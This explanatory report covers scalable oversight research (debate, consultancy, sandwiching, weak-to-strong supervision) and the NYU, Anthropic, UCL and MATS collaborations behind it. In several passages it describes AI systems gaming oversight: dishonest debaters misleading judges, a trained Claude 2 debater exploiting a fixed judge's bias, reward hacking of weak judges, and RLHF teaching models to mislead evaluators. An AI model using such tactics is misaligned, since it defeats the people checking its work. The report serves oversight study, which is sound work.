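# Joint research between AI companies and universities on scalable oversight

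## Scalable oversight and the routes between universities and AI companies

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, give reliable feedback to a more capable AI system. Companies train their chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and when they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them.

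The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, whereas a 2022 definition concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Hiring more people eases a shortage of oversight, but it helps much less when those people cannot follow the work they are checking. The same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence for them comes from research experiments. University and company researchers have run many of these experiments together since 2022.

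### A judge who has not read the story

QuALITY, a published reading test built on long stories, includes a question about how a night in the Jovian Chamber hurt a character named Dennis, other than financially. One answer is that a Martian mugged him and he missed a call-out to capture a space pirate. Another is that he missed the call-out, his employer disciplined him and he lost his girlfriend. Someone who has read the story can choose between the two. Suppose a judge who has not read it must choose, with help only from experts who have read it and may be lying.

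In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on experiments at New York University (NYU) and elsewhere, Julian Michael (2024) explained why researchers use such an artificial setting. The cases that matter are more like a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments that its readers don't know enough to check. Nobody has an answer key in those cases, so researchers can't measure whether an oversight method helped. A story of 5,000 to 8,000 words creates the same gap in knowledge between expert and judge, but the researchers know the right answer.

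In a debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers before a judge, a less informed person or model that must choose an answer after reading the arguments. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

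Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a new fact, and the exchange ends when one side has no answer left that would change the judge's mind.

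Irving and colleagues also gave an analogy from computational complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast but limited computer program. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class called P. If one powerful agent gives it solutions to check, it can solve those in the larger class NP. With two opposed agents and enough turns, it can solve those in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For example, suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures has to be false. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and after enough halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without having counted any primes. The result assumes that the agents play perfectly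 and that the judge makes no mistakes at the last step. Irving and colleagues treated the case of human judges as an open empirical question.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to test whether having an opponent in a debate helps the judge. In consultancy, a single expert, assigned the right answer half the time, tries to persuade the judge. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces a single persuasive system and cannot tell when it is wrong. Consultancy is easy to beat because, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time will lower the judge's accuracy. They added a condition in which the judge answers alone. With AI models in every role, debate beat consultancy on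 all their tasks, but it clearly beat the unaided judge only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, while consultancy produced no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by about six points and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by about six, though the fall was not statistically significant.

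### The 2022 sandwiching study

Debate is one of several methods, and researchers wanted a test that would work for any of them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested an approach she called sandwiching, which places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. Researchers then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could.

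In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the suggestion into an experimental design and ran a first, simplified trial at Anthropic. In the full design, non-experts work with an unreliable model, using the oversight method under study, until they are confident of the result. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts score the outcome only at the end. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works on the first attempt, because with a superhuman system no expert would be there to catch mistakes.

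The 2022 trial relaxed this in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The oversight method was ordinary conversation with a chat assistant of 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. One task used 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and set a five-minute limit.

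| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the best result from the model alone by about ten points on both tasks. The methods they described in their notes help explain the gain. On the exam questions, some asked the model whether each answer option was true or false, resetting the conversation between options so that its earlier mistakes would not carry over. On the stories, they asked for quotations and then searched the text to check that they were real. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

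The trial was small, and some design choices made a clear result more likely. On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant whose score without help (84 percent on MMLU, 89 percent on QuALITY) was far above the other participants' scores and above the model's. The exclusion makes sense because the design requires people who know less than the model, but it also removes cases in which assistance might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no one supervising a superhuman system could do.

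The group's overconfidence is more worrying. When its combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest confidence level, 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time, so a supervisor who acted only on those votes would still have been wrong on almost one question in five.

These scores are for an assistant from 2022 and are weak evidence about current models. The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same three roles to study how someone without software expertise can direct a model that drafts the requirements for a software product. However, sandwiching requires people who are better at the task than the model, or at least an answer key made by such people. Fewer tasks meet this condition as models improve.

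### Weak-to-strong supervision

Another kind of experiment, weak-to-strong supervision, replaces the human supervisors with a weaker model. Researchers train a stronger model on the weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), sets out the procedure. Researchers first train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and use its score as the ceiling, a measure of how well the student could have done.

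The student might simply copy its teacher's errors. It might also do better, since a large model may already have most of the relevant knowledge and need only a rough indication of what the task is. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised strong model − weak teacher)

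Suppose the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 65 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports PGR for an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent when the judge worked without a debate, 74.7 percent when a critic argued against each solution, and 77.3 percent when the correct answers replaced the judge. With the judge-only result in place of the weak teacher's in the formula, debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap, or about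 two percentage points. The researchers put more weight on the later finding that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it, as the model learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### Three routes and what travels along them

University and company researchers have worked together on scalable oversight in three main ways. The first is a joint role, in which someone works at a company while keeping a university position, often on leave. Bowman, for example, works on technical AI safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from an associate professorship at NYU. The second is a fellowship or scholar program, which funds an outsider to do research for a fixed term under a mentor, often a company employee. Anthropic runs its own program, and a separate one, MATS, places fellows with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations. The third is shared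 authorship, in which people from universities and companies write a paper together, with or without a formal arrangement between their employers.

The routes overlap. In the 2023 debate paper by Michael and colleagues, the only two authors affiliated with AI companies (Anthropic and Cohere) were Bowman and David Rein, and both also listed NYU. MATS also lists Bowman as a mentor.

Ideas and drafts move most easily between institutions, but people move too. Cotra thanked Jared Kaplan for comments on a draft of the 2021 post. Kaplan then helped oversee the sandwiching study at Anthropic, and Cotra and Julian Michael were among those who commented on that paper. Kamilė Lukošiūtė reviewed transcripts for the study as an independent researcher and later joined Anthropic.

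Companies and programs mostly fund individual researchers. Anthropic offered fellows in its mid-2026 cohorts a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months. MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. Sums like these pay for small experiments. In the 2024 talk, Michael expected that making debate competitive would take the kind of investment companies have put into RLHF, and thought that organizations with large resources might be best placed to do it.

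Cotra wrote in 2021 that work of this kind was possible mostly inside industry labs, and the sandwiching study did depend on models and infrastructure that Anthropic had not published. Outsiders can now do much of this work without a company's help. They can query commercial models for a fee or download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and retrain. Anthropic's fellows also mainly use these public tools. Training a company's own model still requires the company's help. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate experiment, for example, used a proprietary training algorithm and a proprietary set of mathematics problems.

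Data and code can move in either direction between universities and companies. Anthropic's researchers took both of their 2022 tasks from published test collections. While piloting MMLU, they found recurring formatting errors, and its maintainers corrected the most systematic ones for all later users. Michael and colleagues released the code and data from their debates.

A company can also keep code and data in-house even when it allows researchers to publish a paper. On an NYU web page, *Advising and Admissions*, Bowman tells people who ask about an earlier language-model project that it was done during a Google internship and that the researchers could not take any code or data when they left. The paper was still published, and a co-author had some notes that Google allowed them to share. Ideas, people, money, model access, data and code can all move between a company and a university in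 some form. Which of these depend on the company letting researchers publish their results?

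## One professor at NYU and Anthropic, and a shared program of debate experiments

In 2023, researchers at NYU and Anthropic tried out debate on the same reading test, following a shared research plan. Students did most of the arguing at NYU, while Anthropic used copies of its Claude 2 model, which researchers trained to win. Samuel Bowman, an NYU professor who also worked at Anthropic, linked the two projects. NYU released far more of its material than Anthropic did, so comparing the projects helps show which parts of the work needed a company.

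### Bowman's two posts

Bowman went on research leave from NYU in the summer of 2022. He later wrote on an NYU page that he spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic on the alignment and evaluation of language models. He still advised research at NYU but took no new students. In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, a 2022 recruitment post, he told job applicants that a visiting position at Anthropic would make him a less hands-on mentor for the next year, and he asked for people who could work fairly independently.

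The jobs were in the NYU Alignment Research Group, which Bowman was setting up with about a dozen researchers. The group describes its work as experiments with language models that address longer-term concerns about deploying highly capable AI. In the founding post, on an NYU website, Bowman wrote that another decade or so of progress might bring AI systems to human level at most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning, and that nobody could yet reliably audit or supervise the reasoning of such systems. Training with human feedback might teach a current model to try to tell the truth, but a model with a good enough understanding of its own situation might learn to say whatever its developers believe, whether or not it is true.

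Debate and sandwiching were on the group's first list of projects. Bowman considered debate and a few related methods some of the best-vetted strategies for alignment, but noted that researchers had done little to test whether they work in practice.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, funded the group's first project, on debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about the NYU and Anthropic experiments, also credited Schmidt Futures, the US National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple, BERI and NYU's computing center with supporting NYU's part of the work. The talk did not list Anthropic, although the company employed the professor who raised the money. The group's computing resources were modest by company standards. *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, an early 2023 advertisement from the NYU Alignment Research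 Group, offered recruits the use of more than 30 high-end GPUs "on a good day", shared with other NYU researchers, plus some cloud computing.

The current state of the arrangement is less clear. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had given the group an unrestricted $25,000, and named Bowman as one of its three leaders, alongside He He and Mengye Ren. However, Bowman dates his leadership to 2022–24, and his biography on Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". His dates are probably the better guide to who runs the group from day to day, and his NYU post now looks mostly formal. According to MATS, he leads a research group on AI alignment and welfare at Anthropic.

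### The reading test and two null results

QuALITY, the test with the question about the Jovian Chamber, came from Bowman's research group at NYU. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to find out whether language models could understand texts longer than most of them could then process, but the way they built it also made it suitable for debate.

The researchers hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a text, usually a science fiction story, and wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers each. For each question, five other people each had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered the questions, flagged any that were ambiguous and picked the most tempting wrong answer.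 Writers earned a bonus for questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the careful readers got right.

This process cost $9.10 per question and produced 6,737 usable questions, including a hard subset of 3,360 that most hurried readers got wrong. New readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three, scored 89.1 percent on the hard subset, while the best model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 46.7 percent. The readers' choices of the most tempting wrong answer later let debate researchers cut each question down to two plausible options.

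The first debate experiment on QuALITY, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used people in every role. The researchers paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, so those assigned a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

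The 194 judges came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could look at the full story. Each judge alternated among three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both excerpts and arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the excerpts but no arguments. In a survey afterward, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

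Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never responded to each other. Later in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 candidates, and gave them five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. Judges could abstain if they were unsure.

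The rebuttals made no detectable difference. Judges answered correctly 72.2 percent of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, compared with 74.8 percent when they saw only the excerpts. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure. Accuracy fell to 64.7 percent with arguments and rebuttals and 66.7 percent without, as judges abstained more often. None of the differences between having and not having arguments was statistically significant. Two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing was not an obvious cause.

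Debate may have failed in both studies because the judges could consult the story themselves and had good reason to trust it more than the debaters. A person supervising an AI system on a question beyond human knowledge would have no such source.

### The plan that Bowman and Lanham drafted

In early 2023 Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, drafted a research agenda for debate. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who led Anthropic's experiments, described the agenda's main features in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023).

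The debaters are usually copies of one model, and every question has two possible answers. The judge is usually a person, who first practices on questions with known answers and finds out after each one whether the verdict was right. This teaches the judge which habits of argument lead to correct verdicts. The debaters train at the same time, and because their reward depends on the judge's confidence, they learn what convinces the judge. In Bowman's example, if the judge is 75 percent sure of answer A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B gets a small penalty. Debaters should support their factual claims with evidence that the judge can check, which is a quotation on QuALITY but might be a link to a scientific paper or a piece of runnable code on other questions. The agenda doesn't prescribe a structure for the exchange.

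Bowman and Lanham's plan differs most from the 2018 proposal in what a debater must do to win. Irving and colleagues wanted each debate to follow a single line of argument, and a debater who switched to another lost. A short debate could then stand in for a huge number of possible arguments, because a strong opponent would attack the weakest point in a case. If that point held up, the judge could accept the case without seeing all of it. Bowman and Lanham dropped this inference. Under their plan, the judge evaluates the entire argument, and a debater wins only by making a complete and convincing case. If neither side does so, the judge can leave the question undecided.

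They made this change because of a problem in debates at OpenAI. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions with counterintuitive answers. According to Michael and colleagues, a dishonest debater could present a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes called these obfuscated arguments. A judge who treats an unrefuted argument as proven would side with the dishonest debater, but the Bowman–Lanham rules let the judge decline to decide.

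The drawback is that some questions become impossible to settle. The false count of primes from the 2018 paper is one example. If the honest side must make a complete case for the total, instead of narrowing the dispute to one number, the case is far too long for anyone to read. Bowman acknowledged in his talk that the approach fails wherever the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. If such questions turn out to matter for safety, he said, researchers will have to return to the original idea and solve its remaining theoretical problems.

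Requiring a complete case might make an opponent unnecessary, since the judge could check a single system's argument. Bowman agreed that the two safeguards overlap, but he did not want to depend on human reasoning being infallible, and an opponent might catch what the judge misses. An audience member asked why the plan did not copy peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe. Bowman replied that researchers can't assume a language model's stated position is the one it would best support with evidence. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

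### NYU's half: student debaters

Michael and colleagues ran the NYU experiments between February and August 2023. They mainly used people because language models had until recently been too weak at the task to make interesting debaters. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. Participants took turns as debaters and judges.

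This time judges never saw the story. The judge began each session by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn and could use up to 250 of them for quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, demand evidence or explain what remained unclear. After each round the judge updated the probabilities and either continued or stopped. In consultancy, one expert had the combined text allowance of two debaters, so the judge could read as much in each round as in a debate.

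The judge's score depended on accuracy, confidence and the number of rounds:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90 percent sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25. A judge who is instead 90 percent sure of the wrong answer after two more rounds scores about −3.4. Over many debates, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. The penalty for extra rounds discouraged them from prolonging a debate until the debaters had quoted most of the story. Judges received an hourly wage regardless of their scores and competed for places on a leaderboard.

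The researchers collected 413 sessions. Some used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the human experts, but the judge was always a person.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

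With human experts, debate led judges to the right answer more often than consultancy did, and debates were about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). When Michael and colleagues accounted for different judges taking part in different conditions, p rose to 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The timing of the sessions is another reason for caution, because the team began with human debates and developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023. By the time the group held regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of practice with human debates but were still getting used to consultancy. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore reflect the judges' experience. The scores in the last column were also low. A judge who said 50–50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1, better than the average in every condition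 except human debate.

The debate format brought no gain with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Judges facing a dishonest GPT-4 consultant were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when GPT-4 was defending the truth. Judges could tell from its clumsy lies which side it was on, and they never fully stopped suspecting an honest consultant. GPT-4 also used evidence poorly. In its debates, 35 percent of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent in human debates. A 2024 paper by researchers at University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters.

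Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. In 46 percent of the failed debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38 percent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of the failures, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round in such cases might prevent some of these errors.

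Consultancies failed for a different reason. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expected this problem to get worse with more skilled experts, whereas a more skilled honest debater would miss less. They therefore argued that as AI systems become more capable, debate should improve and consultancy should get worse. The argument is plausible but rests on few cases, since the accuracies in the table imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition. The dishonest debater would also become more skilled, and experiments with human debaters cannot show what happens when training makes both sides much more skilled.

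High confidence was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. Judges who were at least 95 percent sure at the end of a human debate were right 88 percent of the time. This troubled Bowman because the students had worked several hours a week for several months and had often discussed how to judge carefully. He concluded that no easy way remained to make the method robust on this test.

The 2023 study and the two 2022 studies tested different things, so the 2023 result doesn't overturn the earlier null results. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who had the story and excerpts but no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared two ways for judges who otherwise knew nothing to get help from experts. In 91 percent of their debates, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent. They also let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted,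 required debaters to answer the judge's questions, and gave judges no story to skim. Because they made these changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. The accuracy figures from the two years are also not comparable.

Michael and colleagues noted further limits. Their judges had no strong opinions about the stories, so the results are weak evidence about debates on political or moral questions. The experts had read the stories and the judges hadn't, but the experts were not better at reasoning, as a superhuman system might be. There might also be successful dishonest strategies that the students did not discover. QuALITY is also a limited test, because debaters who argue for long enough end up quoting the whole story. NYU researchers soon built a harder test, GPQA, from graduate-level science questions.

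### Anthropic's half: training Claude 2 to debate

Radhakrishnan wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. To avoid this, the new experiment had each debater write one long argument without seeing the other's, and try to anticipate the obvious objections. The judge, another version of Claude 2, read both arguments and chose an answer.

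As at NYU, only the debaters had the full text. Software compared each quotation with the original and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. In one published example, the question is where a character named Dan took another named Blote, and the options are a time machine factory and a prison. The argument for the factory contains several verified quotations about a company called Time, Incorporated. The argument for the prison, which is the correct answer, depends on a passage in which Dan thinks of a place "where they do time" and the machine passes through a barred door, but the software marked this quotation as unverified. The check was strict enough to reject a quotation for a harmless copying error, so a debater arguing for the correct answer could lose its best evidence.

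The training method was self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. One model wrote the arguments for both answers. The judge then produced a raw score for each option, called a logit, from which a model calculates its probabilities. The debater's reward for its argument for A was

reward for A = logit(A) − logit(B)

and its reward for the argument for B was the same number with the opposite sign. If the judge considered A 75 percent likely and B 25 percent likely, the argument for A earned about +1.1 and the argument for B about −1.1. Training made winning arguments more likely in future and losing ones less likely. Nothing in this reward depended on the truth. At first the researchers added a second reward from a model of human preferences, but they found that they could leave it out.

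Only the judge learned from the correct answers. Radhakrishnan trained it on 1,586 questions, in parallel with the debaters, and kept another 500 for testing. In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater had learned to defend the wrong answer by conceding that the right one looked correct at first glance, then asserting that a closer reading supported its own side. The judge favored arguments that opened this way. The problem disappeared once the judge was trained too, though the team expected to have to watch for similar exploits.

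To test whether the arguments helped, Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two options but no arguments.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Over 50 steps of training, the advantage from reading the arguments grew from about six points to almost eleven. The blind judge's scores hardly changed, so the other judge did not improve simply by guessing better from the questions. The debaters also improved, by about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a 100-point advantage corresponds to winning about 64 percent of games.

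In December 2023, Bowman found this encouraging because the system as a whole was getting better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters became more effective. However, when Radhakrishnan used the same judge to compare debaters of different strengths, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The gain in accuracy may therefore owe more to the judge's training than to better arguments. The case for debate as a long-term method depends on better arguments improving accuracy. Judges were also much less accurate when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one, although the trained judge did better in these cases than the untrained one.

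The blind judge's 67 percent is surprisingly high for a choice between two options. NYU's human judges began close to 50–50 on almost every question. However, Michael and colleagues used only fiction, while Anthropic's questions included nonfiction, such as an article about how an American president might hide an affair. General knowledge could help a judge answer the nonfiction questions. Michael and colleagues also warned that many of the stories are freely available online, so a model might remember them from its training. For these reasons, the 84 percent at NYU and the 78 percent at Anthropic do not show that people debate better than Claude 2.

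### What each half released and what it needed

Michael and colleagues published the code for their debating platform and a dataset that others could use to train models. Their paper also includes the instructions they gave GPT-4 and complete transcripts of several debates. Parrish and colleagues had also released their data in 2022, including 2,944 arguments and the judges' verdicts on them.

In the update, Radhakrishnan explained the training procedure in enough detail for a well-equipped team to attempt something similar, but did not include the trained models or the full set of debates. A reader asked in the comments for the transcripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and three examples were added to the post as a result. Someone also replied that sharing more should be possible but was "cumbersome enough" that the team would prefer to wait for a full paper, which had no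 date yet. This must have been Bowman, since the person mentioned a data release by "my NYU group".

The reply contains no mention of a rule against publication and no explanation of what made sharing cumbersome. A finished paper usually comes with more material than a progress report, which explains some of the difference in what the two projects released. Still, Bowman had a leading part in both projects, and they used the same test in the same year. Outsiders could reanalyze only NYU's debates, because for Anthropic's they had just the summary figures and three transcripts.

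Most of the program could be done without an AI company. Freelancers and students produced QuALITY, the one-turn and two-turn debates, and the human half of the 2023 study, and universities could pay for all of it with grants. The work was slow, and Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results. For their GPT-4 sessions, they needed only access to a company's model. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic's, provided credits and access to a version of GPT-4 that could process a whole story at once.

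Training Claude 2 was different, because only Anthropic could alter the model. An outside group could have read the agenda, downloaded QuALITY and written the same reward formula, but it would still have needed a model that could argue about a long story and permission to retrain it.

The two groups shared information before publication. Radhakrishnan thanked several of the NYU researchers for help and feedback, and Bowman worked on the experimental design, writing and funding of the NYU paper. His joint role made this exchange easier and gave both groups a common plan, but it did not let NYU use Anthropic's training system, at least for the experiments NYU published in 2023. When NYU researchers later trained their own debaters for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they used Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

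## A debate paper by UCL, a scholar program and Anthropic

In 2023 a third group, led by a doctoral student at University College London (UCL), began testing debate on QuALITY. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models argue before human and AI judges. Debate clearly beat consultancy, a result NYU had not found when GPT-4 was the expert. The researchers could work from outside the companies that owned the models because they made their main debaters more persuasive without retraining them. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

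### People and money

Akbir Khan led the project and worked on every part of it. His doctoral supervisors at UCL, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, were among the advisers. John Hughes, a machine learning engineer at Speechmatics, ran the experiments with AI judges, and Dan Valentine ran those with human judges. Ethan Perez of Anthropic mentored both of them at MATS. In their contribution notes, Khan and colleagues credit Perez with a "tremendous amount" of the ideas for experiments.

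Samuel Bowman and Ansh Radhakrishnan, who had worked on Anthropic's own debate experiment, also advised. Kshitij Sachan, of both Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, helped build the software. Four of the ten authors had an Anthropic affiliation and four were at UCL. Bowman listed only Anthropic this time, not NYU.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded Khan and Laura Ruis, a UCL researcher who led the writing. Khan also had money from the Effective Ventures Fund and a UCL scholarship. MATS funded Hughes and Valentine for part of the project. Anthropic, the nonprofit FAR AI, and the research access programs of OpenAI and Anthropic provided additional funding. The paper does not give amounts, so the companies' share of the cost is unknown.

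### How MATS places people with company mentors

MATS is an independent nonprofit that runs its program in Berkeley and London. When Hughes and Valentine joined in summer 2023, it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. According to MATS's *John Hughes* page, that cohort had four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. The extension mattered for this paper because Khan's team ran its experiments with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024, well after an eight-week summer placement would have ended.

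MATS now uses rankings from both applicants and mentors to decide whom to offer a place. Applicants first take general tests, and those who want to do empirical research also take tests of coding and research judgment. Applicants then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda, and rank them. Mentors review the applications, often with interviews or trial tasks, and rank the applicants.

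Anthropic's mentors share a stream, which has a single application. The mentors on MATS's *Anthropic* page include Perez, Bowman and Joe Benton, who works on scalable oversight. At the start of the program they pitch projects to the fellows, who can also pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week, then state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and, according to MATS, the main decision-maker at its key milestones. This often gives a company employee a large say in what an outsider works on, even though the company isn't paying their stipend.

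For the 12-week program that begins in January 2027, MATS covers housing, meals and travel on top of the stipend. Fellows on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepted about 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts. In August 2026 MATS also opened a residency for experienced researchers, which lasts 6 to 24 months and has up to 30 places a year.

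MATS has grown since 2023. In winter 2025 it had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors, although 87 people had applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. By August of that year, more than 630 researchers had gone through the program, and they had co-written over 215 papers.

Those totals cover all of AI safety, so they are a poor guide to the program's record on oversight. For winter 2025, MATS reduced the share of work on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and increased the share on evaluation, oversight and control. One result was *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, Jackson Kaunismaa and Arjun Panickssery. They argued that earlier experiments, especially on debate, do not generalize to other oversight methods, and released software that compares methods by how much each one favors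 telling the truth over deceiving the judge. MATS also lists a study of how RLHF can teach models to mislead their evaluators, which was led by a fellow, Jiaxin Wen, and co-authored by Khan, Perez and Bowman, among others.

### Access to the models

Khan's team used most of its models through APIs, which let a program send text to a model and receive an answer. API users usually pay by the amount of text, and this experiment needed a lot. In the main version, each of the two debaters produced at least 16 candidate arguments in each of three rounds, which makes at least 96 per debate and 38,400 for 400 questions. Credits from the companies therefore helped, even though the models were commercially available.

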